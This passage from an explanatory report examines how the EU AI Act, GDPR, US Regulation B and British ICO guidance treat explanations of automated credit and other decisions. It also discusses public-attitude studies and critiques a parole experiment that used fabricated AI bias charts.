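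Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union changed the timetable in an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cobalt notes that the listed uses include creditworthiness assessment and recruitment.

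It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It belongs to a different chapter, which the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone, so on paper the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027. The new provisions on dates don't resolve this conflict. An applicant refused this autumn could argue that she already has the right, and the lender could answer that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

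Systems already in use may remain exempt for longer, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to high-risk systems introduced before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a lender start using a network in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and owe applicants no explanation under Article 86 for years. But developers and users of public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. The amended Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the ruling in CK's case is the firmer basis for a request now.

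### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so a confidence score would not satisfy the duty. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a lender remains responsible for the notice when another company provides the model.

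Lenders often take the reasons they give from a checklist of common reasons on a sample form. The CFPB's *Adverse Action Notification Requirements and Proper Use of Sample Forms* (2023), a circular from the American consumer finance regulator, states that a lender using AI may not tick the nearest reason on the list when it isn't the real one.

The CFPB withdrew a number of its guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the guidance. In April 2026 the CFPB also published changes to Regulation B, which have been in force since 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists the main changes, and the duty to give reasons is not among them.

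One of the changes does make the reasons less useful. Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. An applicant may still learn that her postcode counted against her, but Regulation B now offers her less support if she complains that scoring by postcode excludes far more Black applicants than white ones.

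A feature list fits the American duty best, provided it names the reasons that actually mattered. A single counterfactual could easily leave out another principal reason. The choice of explanation method can therefore affect whether a lender complies. In the loan example, the Shapley values and the counterfactuals both identify the missed payment and high debt as the main reasons. If two methods disagreed about the main reason, as Krishna and colleagues found they often do, the lender would have to find out which was right before sending the letter.

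The table summarises how each kind of information fits the rules. Entries with "probably" are interpretations of the rules' wording that courts have not yet tested.

| Rule | Confidence score alone | Counterfactual | Feature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | No | Can be enough | Probably, if it shows how the data affected the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not | Probably only in part | Probably, with an account of the system's role |
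| AI Act, Article 13 (information for the lender) | Useful, but not enough | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |
| US Regulation B | No | Probably not, if it leaves out another main reason | Yes, if the reasons are specific, accurate and the main ones |

### British advice on matching explanations to context

British data protection law also lets people contest significant automated decisions and obtain information about them. The regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, lists an organisation's field as the first consideration in deciding what is suitable. It says lenders largely need fully transparent systems because they have to justify their decisions rigorously. In medicine, safety standards put more weight on testing and validating performance.

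The ICO also advises organisations to avoid black boxes when they use data about people's behaviour or social characteristics, because of the risk of discrimination. It accepts more complex models for biological or physical data, such as when predicting protein structures, but warns that bias can arise there as well. Some information about people is harder to classify, such as phone motion-sensor readings or social media posts. The guidance treats it as social data if it contributes to decisions about individuals. A lender that used GPS location to assess credit risk would have to record what the location was supposed to indicate about an applicant and why that was relevant.

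Under the guidance, an organisation may still use a black box if it has considered the risks and has tools that explain the results well enough for the setting. It should tell its staff and the people affected that these tools don't give a full picture. It should also combine several kinds of explanation, including the importance of each variable, how variables interact, and counterfactuals that show people what they could change. Combining explanations is sensible, since the Shapley values in the loan example hid the interaction between debt and missed payments. But a refused applicant may not read several kinds of explanation, and the guidance doesn't show that people understand the combination better than one well-chosen counterfactual.

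Some banks and insurers train a black box "challenger" on the same data as their readable model, and use it to check that model's performance or to find useful variables. Decisions about customers come from the readable model. If the challenger's results start to influence those decisions, the ICO wants the organisation to explain the challenger to the same standard.

### What the public prefers

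Citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss a question before voting, have drawn a similar line between medicine and other fields. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two held in the UK, each with 18 jurors who met for five days. The jurors chose between more accurate systems and systems that gave better explanations. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. For screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They thought explanations would help rejected people improve their prospects and help others find bias in the systems.

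*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People generally wanted AI to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce. But when they had to choose, they prioritized accuracy over interpretability in those same situations.

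The two results conflict for a case like parole, which has high stakes but resembles the jurors' question about offenders. Five days of discussion may have led jurors to think of uses for explanations that a survey respondent wouldn't consider in a few minutes. With only 36 jurors, though, the differences between fields could partly reflect who happened to take part.

Participants in both studies were asked to assume that explanations reduce accuracy. For data like loan records this is often false, as the results for readable models on the FICO data show, so someone who prefers accuracy may not have to give up an explanation to get it. A survey also can't settle whether people have a right to reasons. Most people will never be refused parole because of a faulty score, and their willingness to do without explanations doesn't cancel the claim of someone who is.

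### Showing a decision-maker that the AI may be biased

A prisoner might also benefit from an explanation that only the parole board sees, if it led the board to treat groups more equally. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who had no special training. Half were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles the researchers had adapted from COMPAS records, so that criminal histories and rates of reoffending were the same for each race and sex.

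Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart supposedly showed how biased the AI was between ethnic groups and how much each feature contributed to the bias. No real AI was involved. The recommendations were right half the time, and the bias figures in the charts were random.

The researchers measured fairness by the gap between a participant's accuracy for the two groups, regardless of which group did better. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, gives the average gap expected by chance if participants had no bias and were right 60% of the time.

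| | No AI | AI recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap between races, in percentage points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap between sexes, in percentage points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from luck | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the gaps shrink almost exactly as they would by luck alone. Without AI, each participant judged only four Black and four white candidates, so one answer changed a group's accuracy by 25 percentage points. With AI, each participant judged 16 candidates from each group, so one answer changed it by about six. The researchers knew the unequal numbers might matter and report that a simulation run before the experiment found no significant effect. Judging by the arithmetic, there probably was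 an effect, at least for this measure, and an experiment with equal numbers of decisions would be much more convincing.

The researchers also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts. The 45% is odd because half the candidates reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time, more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The average could still be 45% if the researchers gave a score of zero to participants who denied nobody. Denying nobody would happen more often with eight decisions than with 32.

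Participants found the system less usable with the charts, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 with recommendations alone and 76 without AI. They correctly judged how biased the AI was 65% of the time and identified the group it treated unfairly 60% of the time. They followed the recommendations 57% of the time with the charts and 59% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The charts didn't describe an actual model, so the experiment could at most show how people react to a warning of bias. A parole board using a real system would also need the warning to be true, or it might correct for a bias that wasn't there and treat another group of prisoners unfairly.
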